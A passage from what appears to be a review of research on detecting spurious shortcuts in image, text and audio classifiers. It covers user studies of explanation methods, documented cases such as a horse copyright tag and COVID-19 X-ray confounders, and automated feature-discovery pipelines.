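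In their written reasons, some participants rejected colour because they had seen both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies. They assumed that a relevant feature must fit every picture, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others looked for a tendency and coped better with exceptions. A shortcut that the model uses only in doubtful cases will produce many exceptions, and colour predicted the animal only when the limbs were in an ambiguous position.

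All participants had a list of attributes to check, so the study is closer to confirmation than to discovery. Even so, about two in five people with the grid dismissed the colour bias.

### Planted words in film reviews

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) had participants name the feature themselves. The researchers planted six neutral adjectives, six common first names, or male and female pronouns in the training data of a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Nine graduate students experienced with similar models tried to find the planted words. They knew that the artifacts were specific words whose presence or absence correlated with the label, but not which words.

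For each task, a student saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, with one of three kinds of explanation. The first ranked influential training reviews. The second used integrated gradients to mark important words in the misclassified review. The third combined the two by marking the words that made the training reviews influential, much like the later method for pictures of sheep. Students could also type in their own sentences and see how the model responded.

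| Explanation | Planted words found | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Marked words in the review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Marked words in training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

When the explanations were whole training reviews, students found an average of only 3.7% of the planted words. That would be the average if, for instance, one student had found a third of the words and the other eight had found none. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that students mostly gave up early with this explanation because they had to work out for themselves why a long review was influential.

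The researchers also saw no obvious anomaly when they read the influential training examples for a classifier of hateful tweets. Marking the important words drew their attention to "you", "@" and "!". To test the classifier directly, they then hid single words from it. Hiding "you" changed 13.6% of predictions, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The classifier therefore relied on "you", but whether the word is spurious is debatable, since many insults address somebody directly.

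Marked words clearly helped students more than whole reviews did, but nine students are too few to rank the two kinds of marking confidently. No one attempted the task with only the misclassified reviews and the ability to try out sentences. That would have been a demanding comparison, because students could test a suspected word within seconds. Even when they could run such tests and had the best of the three explanations, they missed more than half of the planted words.

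### The same failures, different hypotheses

In all these experiments except the one with discussion groups, the researchers had created the fault. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) instead used the ordinary mistakes of a model that detects objects in photographs. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 pictures and described a kind of picture on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. They wrote 180 of these hypotheses.

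Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, formed some of the groups by collecting similar pictures that the model often got wrong. Other groups were random samples of the model's errors and served as a baseline. The students did not know which method had produced which group, and none of the groups came with an explanation of the model's reasoning.

The researchers then tested each hypothesis on other pictures that matched the description. They counted it as correct if:

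accuracy on all pictures of the object − accuracy on pictures that match the description > 20 percentage points

The researchers could find enough matching pictures for 136 hypotheses. The share of these that were correct was 35% for random errors (the baseline), 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant.

Students found the programs' groups easier to describe than groups of random errors, and their descriptions fit more of the pictures, about 13 out of 20 compared with 9. But hypotheses that fit well were no more likely to be correct. For the two programs together, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fit at least 15 of the 20 pictures.

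For example, suppose a model misses 30% of all broccoli and also 30% of broccoli on pizza. It would then miss the broccoli in about 60 of 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza. A program that looks for errors might collect 15 of those misses and 5 successes. All 20 pictures match the description "broccoli on pizza", and the model fails on 75% of them, even though it misses broccoli on pizza no more often than other broccoli.

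Three students looked at each group. For the groups from the two programs, all three gave the same hypothesis only 25% of the time and three different ones 30% of the time. Such disagreement is useful if a team collects and tests all the suggestions, but an engineer working alone risks finding one description that fits and collecting new photographs based on it without testing it.

A correct hypothesis in this study also does not establish that the model relies on a spurious feature. It identifies where the model fails, but the cause could be a shortcut, small objects or poor lighting.

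### Clinicians and biased models

People who use a model at work usually have a task other than looking for its faults. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73.0% of the time. Predictions from systematically biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When image explanations accompanied the biased predictions, the drop was 9.1 points, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

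The clinicians were asked to diagnose patients, not to describe the model, so some may have noticed something odd without changing their diagnosis. Each clinician also saw only a few cases, which makes a pattern across patients hard to spot. But a main reason for showing explanations to clinicians is to protect patients from a biased model, and in this experiment the explanations gave little protection.

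In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (May 2026), Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and other feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on examples or concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions.

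The review set out to collect data on understandability, trust, decision-making, actionability and preference. A clinician can find an explanation clear and helpful without noticing that the model relies on a hospital tag, so high scores on most of these outcomes are weak evidence that explanations help people discover spurious features. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. The film-review experiment, which had nine students, would also have fallen below that minimum.

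### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they gave people different information and asked them for different things:

| Study | What participants knew | What they had to do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, wolves | No feature named | Describe how the classifier works | Their own answers before the explanations |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | The breeds and the task | Rate readiness for sale | Other heatmaps and a normal model |
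| Sixt and colleagues | Five attributes to check | Mark each as relevant or not | Grid of predictions |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | The artifacts were words | Name the words | Other explanations |
| Johnson and colleagues | The model had failed on these pictures | Describe where it fails | Random errors |

Before the explanations, 44% of the students named snow, about the same as the 43% to 59% who identified the toy animals' colour from a grid of predictions, even though snow is so visible. The two features differed more in how well an explanation could show them. Snow lies in its own part of the picture, so highlighting that part nearly identifies it. Colour is in the same place as shape and posture, and people identified it more often only when the explanation changed the colour itself.

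The choice of examples may matter as much as the explanation. The students who looked at film reviews, like those who looked at wolves, saw mistakes the model made on test data where the planted feature no longer correlated with the label. An engineer may have no such mistakes to look at. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, a better choice of failures doubled the share of correct hypotheses without any explanation of the model's reasoning.

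Scoring also affects which studies look successful. Few people would write "snow" by luck, but someone guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so 59% for colour may reflect less knowledge than 44% for snow. However, Ribeiro and colleagues counted snow as found if a student named it as a possible feature, and they did not test a clean classifier, so a student who suspected the background of every picture would have scored perfectly. Sixt and colleagues did include irrelevant attributes, and the drawback of the counterfactuals appeared on those attributes.

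## How unexpected shortcuts were found in real models

In most of those experiments, the researchers had planted the fault, so they knew there was something to find. Case reports instead describe shortcuts that models learned from ordinary data. A report is stronger evidence that explanations can uncover unknown shortcuts if a heatmap raised the first suspicion than if researchers made the heatmap after noticing a drop in accuracy. In either case, someone still has to change the suspected feature and check whether the model's output changes.

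### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

One of the best-documented cases is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two models trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in several areas of a picture and applies a linear rule to the summary. Test results gave no reason to distrust either model. On horses, average precision, a score for ranking pictures with the object above pictures without it, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

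The suspicion came from heatmaps that the team made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the model's output back layer by layer and divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel scores add up to the output. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where the picture had a copyright tag. The researchers then checked the photographs and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had reported them, although the collection had been a standard benchmark for years.

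To test the suspicion, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Across the test set, this classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of horses in pictures with the tag than in those without it.

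This was a real discovery, but the circumstances made it easier. The researchers had a second model whose heatmaps looked sensible, which made the odd ones stand out. The tag was also a distinct mark in the same part of each picture, and it was obviously unrelated to horses.

### Grouping heatmaps instead of reading them one by one

Reading heatmaps individually takes a lot of time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. For the horse pictures, it works as follows:

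1. Compute an LRP heatmap for the class "horse" for every test picture of a horse.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the scores within each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that are most similar to it.
4. Find groups of heatmaps that have many links among themselves and few to the rest.
5. Look at examples from each group and decide whether the model is using a legitimate feature.

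The fourth step uses a matrix W with a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. A second matrix, D, has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The method computes the eigenvalues of:

L = D − W

Suppose the heatmaps form two groups with no links between them. Let v be a list with a 1 for each heatmap in the first group and a 0 for each in the second. For a heatmap in the first group, the corresponding entry of Lv is its number of links minus the number of its linked neighbours in that group, which is zero. For a heatmap in the second group, every term is zero. So Lv = 0, and the same holds for the second group, which means that each isolated group adds one eigenvalue of zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero. A jump from several small eigenvalues to a much larger one then suggests how many groups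 there are. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

Grouping the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps revealed four ways it recognised a horse: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other signs of a riding event, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide pictures. Grouping the photographs themselves or the network's heatmaps did not separate out the tagged pictures. The groups from the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps therefore reflected what that classifier was doing and not just which pictures looked alike.

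Since the team already knew about the tag, this result only shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. Their result for aeroplanes is better evidence that it can discover unknown ones. They had looked through the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong with the aeroplane class. SpRAy showed unusually large jumps between the eigenvalues for "aeroplane", and one small group of heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network needed square inputs, so the team had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which produced smooth blue strips when the aeroplane was in flight.

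They tested the suspicion by filling the strips with random noise, a random colour or sky blue. Noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most, and a random colour lowered it more than sky blue did. On pictures without an aeroplane, sky-blue strips raised the score. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves, so the shortcut was weak, which may be why people had missed it.

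A person using SpRAy still has to decide which groups to inspect and whether, for example, hurdles are a fair reason to expect a horse. SpRAy compares where the scores fall, so it is best suited to marks that keep appearing in the same place. For a model that measures only brightness, the groups would reflect the layout of the pictures. Newer pipelines automate more of the inspection.

### COVID-19 and the source of the X-rays

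In the COVID-19 case, the data gave reason to suspect a shortcut before anyone drew a heatmap. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that accurately detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the label perfectly.

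They trained the same type of network on 408 positive X-rays, collected from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It did well on new images from those sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They then trained on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. Performance again dropped on outside data, so choosing more similar sources had not solved the problem.

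A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models showed the same drop. The original model still showed it when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so the drop is unlikely to be due only to the two sources defining the disease differently.

The heatmaps revealed more features that the network might have been using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers for the left and right side of the body, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Zech and colleagues had already found that side markers help identify the hospital, so the finding about markers was closer to confirmation than to discovery.

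DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The GANs changed how opaque the lungs were, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the combined changes were enough to switch the classification, but this result doesn't show which of them mattered.

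To find that out, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between positive and negative images and, as a control, swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the output significantly more. The control makes this a better test than the edited horse pictures, because any edit can disturb a network a little. The researchers also moved the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray, imitating a difference in how the two sources positioned patients, and this raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

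Testing a model at another hospital might not reveal some shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in outside data too. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a model that uses it will seem to generalise. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on shared shortcuts.

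All the features they tested by hand have a definite place in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check for cues that have no single location, such as sharpness or contrast. Researchers train each network to detect one of these properties, then test whether it can separate positive from negative X-rays in a collection. The networks could do so in COVIDx, an early public collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can confirm a distributed signal once someone has named it, but it tests the data rather than any particular model.

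### Using recorded information about patients and scanners

Hospitals also record information that can reveal a shortcut without a heatmap. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used such metadata to show that a model relied on patient characteristics and on the scanner.

Suppose a hospital X-rays 100 patients on each of two scanners, and 60 of the patients on scanner A have a fracture but only 10 of those on scanner B do. A model that recognised only the scanner would have an AUC of 0.77, which might look like moderate skill at finding fractures. If the researchers compared only patients from the same scanner, the model's AUC would be 0.5. A model that had learned to detect fractures would keep most of its performance in that comparison.

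This method also confirms suspected features, because the hospital's records supply the list of features to test. It can detect distributed signals, since it doesn't require knowing how one scanner's images differ from another's, but it can't detect anything the hospital didn't record.

Metadata can also make a feature look like a shortcut when the model ignores it. Both of Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifiers seemed to do better on horse pictures with hurdles in them. The heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier did highlight the hurdles, but those for the neural network highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, which showed that the suspicion was mistaken for that model. People tend to photograph jumping horses from the front, so hurdles went along with a particular pose, and it was impossible to tell from the metadata alone which of the two mattered.

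### A patient's race in medical images

In all these cases, the researchers could eventually name a feature, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) could not. Their study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, is the main real example of a distributed signal. Earlier work had found that diagnostic models performed differently across racial groups even when their only input was a chest X-ray. One possible reason was that the models could recognise a patient's race, although radiologists generally believe this is almost impossible from such images.

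The researchers trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported for themselves, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. On X-rays, the networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 at outside hospitals. The team then tried to find out how, by giving models only one possible cue or by removing information from the images:

| What the model had to work with | AUC |
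|---|---|
| Complete chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Chest X-rays with the areas highlighted by heatmaps hidden | at least 0.67 |

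Heatmaps did not highlight any region consistently. The researchers also divided X-rays into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference to performance, and a single square was usually enough to perform almost as well as with the whole image. This may explain why the heatmaps didn't help. If nearly every part of an image contains the cue, a heatmap can correctly highlight any of them without showing the viewer what the cue is.

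Degrading the images did not isolate it either. Performance dropped when the team removed enough fine detail, but networks also did well on images that contained only fine detail. Some of these images no longer looked like X-rays to the team's radiologists. When the training data had an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, and the main text does not explain the drop. A smaller training set could be the reason, but disease may also have contributed more than the other tests suggest.

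The finding may not hold for every type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well to other institutions. The paper attributes what success they had in predicting race to known confounders, which are other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

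Gichoya and colleagues showed that a model can extract race from an image when trained to do so, but not that a model trained to diagnose pneumonia uses race. They are inconsistent on this point, acknowledging that the study established no new disparities in performance but also claiming that models "appear to make use of this capability". The direct test would be to change the cue in an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers, but this requires isolating the cue, which Gichoya and colleagues could not do.

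### Hiding the part that should matter

A newer method requires no list of suspected shortcuts, only knowledge of which part of an image doctors need for a diagnosis. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid that part and checked whether the model still worked.

Researchers used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, one of the collections in the COVID-19 study, and five diagnoses. They trained separate networks on complete images, on images with the lungs hidden, and on images with only the lungs visible. The mask followed the outline of the lungs in some versions and was a box around them in others. The AUC was at least 0.74 even when the whole box was hidden. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the diagnosis.

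For every diagnosis, the network trained on complete images did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs. By comparison, a radiology resident who looked at images with the relevant part hidden found only two of the 35 cases of the five conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when the mask follows the outline of the lungs.

That case also calls for caution, because some of the conditions leave real signs outside the lungs, and a mask that follows the lungs' outline still reveals their shape. Networks trained on images without lungs have to use other information. As with race, their success shows only what information is available. Sourget and colleagues accept that their method indicates a risk of shortcuts but does not prove that a shortcut exists.

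The researchers used SHAP to look for the features involved. For enlarged hearts, it highlighted pacemakers in some images, a plausible shortcut because people with heart disease often have them. In images without the relevant region, it highlighted areas at the edge of the picture that the researchers could see no reason for the model to use. They suggest that explaining single images may miss cues such as the noise of a particular scanner. Masking therefore gave them good grounds to suspect shortcuts, but SHAP helped them identify only some of the features involved.

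Masking can also miss a shortcut inside the relevant region. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors look at the optic disc. With the disc hidden, the AUCs were 0.44 and 0.58, close to chance, as they should be. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc only in pictures of eyes with glaucoma, the AUC of a network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. The network was apparently using the size of the disc, which on its own is not a sign of glaucoma, and a heatmap highlighting the disc would have looked reasonable.

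### Shortcuts learned without labels

Many current systems start from a general-purpose model trained without labels for any particular task, and developers then build classifiers on top of it. A flaw in the general model can carry over to all of them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such flaws with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of images x and x′ is:

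similarity = Φ₁(x)Φ₁(x′) + Φ₂(x)Φ₂(x′) + …

BiLRP traces each factor back to the parts of its image and multiplies the results to get a score for every pair of parts. The user sees lines connecting the parts responsible for the similarity.

For PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, the lines between two COVID-19 X-rays connected pieces of text. A classifier built on this model had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative cases. But its false positive rate was 40% on X-rays from the online collection that DeGrave and colleagues had also used. This is consistent with the classifier relying on text, which positive and negative images from this collection share. However, the test set included only 25 negative X-rays from the collection, ten of which were misclassified.

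Their test with truck photographs is more convincing. BiLRP showed that CLIP, the general model behind PubMedCLIP, matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers put a logo on every test picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, the classifier scored 85.2% without the logos and 85.0% with them. Earlier work had already linked logos to garbage trucks in ordinary classifiers, so the feature was not new.

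Kauffmann and colleagues also found a distributed signal. They studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares a new picture x with pictures u of flawless products. The greater the squared distance to the nearest ones, the more likely a defect. It worked surprisingly well for such a crude method, which made them want to know why. A pixel heatmap mostly highlighted the defects, but part of the score came from the background, where there was nothing to see. They then rewrote the distance in terms of fixed wave patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, from coarse to fine:

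‖x − u‖² = (v₁ᵀ(x − u))² + (v₂ᵀ(x − u))² + …

The two sides are equal, so the detector is unchanged, but each term now gives the contribution of one level of detail. Much of the unexplained background score came from very fine detail. To test the practical effect, the team switched to a better method of resizing the pictures, which smooths such detail away. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, because the distances had shrunk and more of the faulty products fell below the threshold. Blurring all pictures slightly before detection almost eliminated the difference between the two resizing methods.

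"Shortcut" is a loose term here, since the detector never learned from labels. But the case shows that an explanation can reveal a distributed signal if it uses terms that describe the signal simply. Such an explanation would assign the brightness model's entire score to the single coarsest pattern. The user still has to choose suitable terms. Separating fine from coarse detail did not help with race, because the networks could recognise it from either.

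Kauffmann and colleagues present their results as the first evidence of such effects in unsupervised learning. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every anomaly detector it examined relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

### The searches nobody reports

These cases show that explanations can help people find shortcuts nobody had planted, but not how often this works, because people seldom publish searches that found nothing. If 1,000 teams each examined a model with an unknown shortcut and 5% found it, there would be 50 success stories. There would also be 50 if 10,000 teams looked and 0.5% succeeded, so someone who read only the success stories couldn't tell which success rate was the real one.

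The aeroplane case is a rare documented example of a failed search. The team that developed LRP had examined heatmaps for every class and overlooked the borders. This failure is known only because SpRAy later found what the team had missed. If SpRAy had also missed the borders, the paper would probably have described the network as sound.

The horse tag went unnoticed for almost a decade, and Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that it would probably still be unknown without methods such as LRP. But nobody knows how many people looked at heatmaps from other flawed models in that time and saw nothing odd.

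The published cases probably also over-represent shortcuts that are easy to show and test, such as a copyright tag. A cue that nobody can describe is harder to publish, especially when a puzzling heatmap is the only evidence. Gichoya and colleagues could publish without naming the cue because the ability to recognise race was itself a striking result, and Sourget and colleagues could report unexplained edges because they also had the masking results.

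False alarms also go unreported, because a team that suspects a feature, edits it out and sees no change in the output will usually move on to the next one. To estimate how often searches succeed and how often they mislead, researchers would have to choose a set of models in advance and report every search, including the suspicions that proved wrong. They would also need to know which shortcuts the models contained, as they do in tests with planted artifacts.

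## Methods that propose candidate features automatically

A program that searches for shortcuts can record every feature it tried, including the suspicions that proved wrong, which teams reading heatmaps seldom do. Newer methods also automate a step that Spectral Relevance Analysis left to a person, which is thinking of the feature behind each group of heatmaps.

Most of these methods use a generator, often a language model, to produce many candidate features. They rank the candidates by how strongly they correlate with a label or with the errors of the model being studied, then alter the promising ones in real inputs and measure whether that model's output changes. The last step matters because a description can fit a set of failures without being correct, as with many of the hypotheses that Johnson and colleagues' students wrote.

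This turns one hard discovery into many easy confirmations. The engineer would no longer have to think of the hospital tag, because the program would try it along with hundreds of other features. Her chance of success would be:

P(found) = P(proposed) × P(ranked high enough, if proposed) × P(confirmed, if ranked high enough)

Better statistics can raise the last two factors, but if the generator cannot describe the feature, the first factor is zero and more testing will not help.

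### Objects and phrases as candidates

The simplest way to propose candidate features is to take them from an existing list. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, used the object labels in COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators had marked the pixels of each labelled object. Their method, SPIRE, goes through all pairs of objects and measures how often hiding one changes the model's prediction for the other. In photographs containing both a tennis racket and a person, hiding the people changed the prediction for "tennis racket" 63% of the time. The model was right on 86.6% of racket pictures with people in them and 41.2% of those without. A heatmap of one picture containing both could have led a viewer to conclude that the model ignored the person.

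SPIRE also finds objects that count against a class. For example, a model may learn that a picture with a cat in it does not contain a tie. The user only has to decide which of the strong patterns are spurious. However, the method can only propose objects that the annotators marked, so it would probably miss a copyright tag.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, took candidates from captions instead. Their method, BEE, has a captioning program describe the training pictures, extracts key phrases and discards those related to any of the classes. It then uses CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. The weights for each class start out equal to CLIP's numbers for the class name, and training moves them towards whatever helps to predict the label. For class k with weights wₖ and a phrase c with numbers M(c):

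score = wₖ · M(c) − (the smallest value of wⱼ · M(c) for any class j)

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, "firemen" scored highly for the class "fire truck". To check this, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised the bird in every picture of the first set but in only 5.3% of the second. It labelled 93.4% of the second set as fire trucks, although none of the pictures contained one. Ten other networks trained on ImageNet also did worse on the second set, with accuracies between 4.6% and 81.5%.

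Because BEE examines the trained weights, engineers can use it even if they have no pictures on which the model fails. But Păduraru and colleagues report full tests of this kind for only three concepts, so most entries on BEE's long lists remain suspicions. The filter also discards every phrase related to a class, so BEE misses any shortcut that is itself one of the other 999 classes.

### Rules that a computer can run

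For text, a candidate feature can be written as code, which is more exact than a phrase. Ravuru and Srivastava found shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa with UNMASK, a method that first shows a language model batches of training examples without their labels. The language model proposes surface patterns that a correct answer should not depend on and writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any input. For example, a rule might be true whenever the second sentence contains "never". Another language model checks that the code matches its description, and the program merges near-duplicates.

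Labels come in only at the ranking stage. The program splits the data into a discovery set and a validation set, then applies Fisher's exact test to every combination of rule and label. The test gives a p-value, the probability that an association at least this strong would arise by chance. Suppose 10 of 20 sentence pairs are contradictions, and a rule is true for 6 pairs, all of them contradictions. If the rule had nothing to do with the label, the probability of this would be:

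C(10, 6) / C(20, 6) = 210 / 38,760 ≈ 0.0054

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

That would be convincing for a single rule, but a search tests many. With 100 rules and three labels there are 300 tests, and at the usual 5% level about 15 would pass even if every rule were useless. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i, out of m, at which:

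pᵢ ≤ 0.05 × i / m

Every rule up to that position passes. Among 300 tests, a p-value of 0.0054 passes only if at least 32 other p-values are also low. The surviving rules must then pass again on the validation set, which was not used to select them. The program also drops rules that are true for nearly all of a class, since these may be part of the class's definition, and keeps the ten best remaining rules.

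To test whether a model uses a rule, GPT-4o, a language model, rewrites examples so that the rule no longer applies but the meaning stays the same. Running the rule shows whether the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. For each example, the program computes:

Δp = p(associated label, rewritten text) − p(associated label, original text)

The rule counts as a shortcut if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 still had the correct label.

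The models did not always use the strongest association, so ranking by association alone would not have shown which rules each model relied on. On MNLI, the odds of "contradiction" were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this combination. RoBERTa also ignored three other rules for contradiction that BERT used.

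Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on two collections of film reviews. It found ten words or patterns in each that predicted the label, and 13 of the 20 occurred often enough to test. None passed the causal check, which they take as a sign that it works. This is weaker evidence than a test on a clean model would provide, because the rewrites preserve meaning. A model that responds equally to "terrible" and "awful" will barely react when one replaces the other, so the result shows only that the model didn't depend on those particular words.

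A confirmed rule is not necessarily spurious either. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, one of UNMASK's confirmed rules concerned derogatory language, which is hard to call a spurious reason for finding a comment toxic. Six of the ten rules instead contained words for demographic groups. Together they covered six of the eight groups that annotators had marked in the data, missing "male" and "female". The ten single words most associated with the labels were all insults and covered none of the groups.

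The need for executable rules also prevents UNMASK from detecting shortcuts based on topic or style, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. They ran the discovery stages on examples used to test reward models, which score a language model's answers. For one set of tasks, none of 95 candidates showed a significant association. They note that the data may have contained no surface pattern, or one that their rules couldn't express, and that the search can't distinguish between these possibilities.

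### A vote among captioners

Sound is harder to turn into rules, so *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* uses captions again. Its pipeline divides each recording into tenths of a second, masks different parts and measures how the classifier's output changes. It then silences all but the most important 10% and has six audio-language models describe what remains. Another language model condenses each audio-language model's descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts per class. The pipeline keeps a concept if it came from at least three of the six models' descriptions.

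The researchers trained models on real recordings in which a second sound always accompanied the target. Four of the five models learned the second sound as a shortcut. The pipeline returned "Laughter" for the applause detector, "Male Speech" for the car detector, and "Speaking" for the liquid detector, where the planted sound was female speech. For the bird detector, which relied on wind, the pipeline returned only "Continuous Sound". One captioner named the wind, but the vote eliminated its answer. Voting helps filter out sounds that a captioner reports by mistake, but it also removes a correct name that only one captioner can supply.

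The claim that the pipeline raised no false alarms needs qualifying, because for models trained on clean data the researchers checked only whether the target class appeared among the concepts and did not penalise additional ones. The concepts for the clean applause model included "Beep" and "Explosion", and more captioners agreed on "Beep" than on "Applause". Half of the 30 recordings turned out to have tags for music, which can sound like a beep when cut off abruptly. The researchers treat this as evidence that the pipeline can discover unexpected shortcuts.

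The model might rely on the music, but the study didn't remove the music and check whether the model's output changed. Masking shows that certain moments matter, but not which sounds in them matter, and agreement between captioners shows only that they heard something similar. Without altering the named sound and testing the model again, we can't tell whether "Beep" is a discovery or a false alarm.

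### How a blind spot enters the search

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows how a single instruction can keep an automated search from finding a shortcut. In one test, the model had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The spurious feature was gender, since most of the blond people in the collection are women. For each class, the method compares pictures that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong with training pictures that it gets right most confidently. For the blond class, 27% of the first group showed men, compared with 1% of the second.

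A vision-language model captioned the pictures, and a language model listed the differences between 50 captions from each set. On its own, this comparison missed gender in all three runs. The language model was prompted to list differences in setting or context, "not the identity or parts of the main object".

The instruction to exclude the main object makes sense for bird pictures, because a model that recognises a bird by its beak is not using a shortcut, and the shortcuts are usually in the background. But in a portrait the main object is the person, so on CelebA the instruction excluded gender, which was the shortcut. A user who saw only the resulting list would find some plausible differences and no sign that the search had left out gender.

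The full method did propose gender, because it had another generator that was not instructed to exclude people. This generator collected nouns and adjectives from the captions, used CLIP to score how well each word matched each picture, and kept words whose scores differed between the two sets. Using several generators is therefore a sensible precaution, though these two shared a weakness because both took their words from the same captions.

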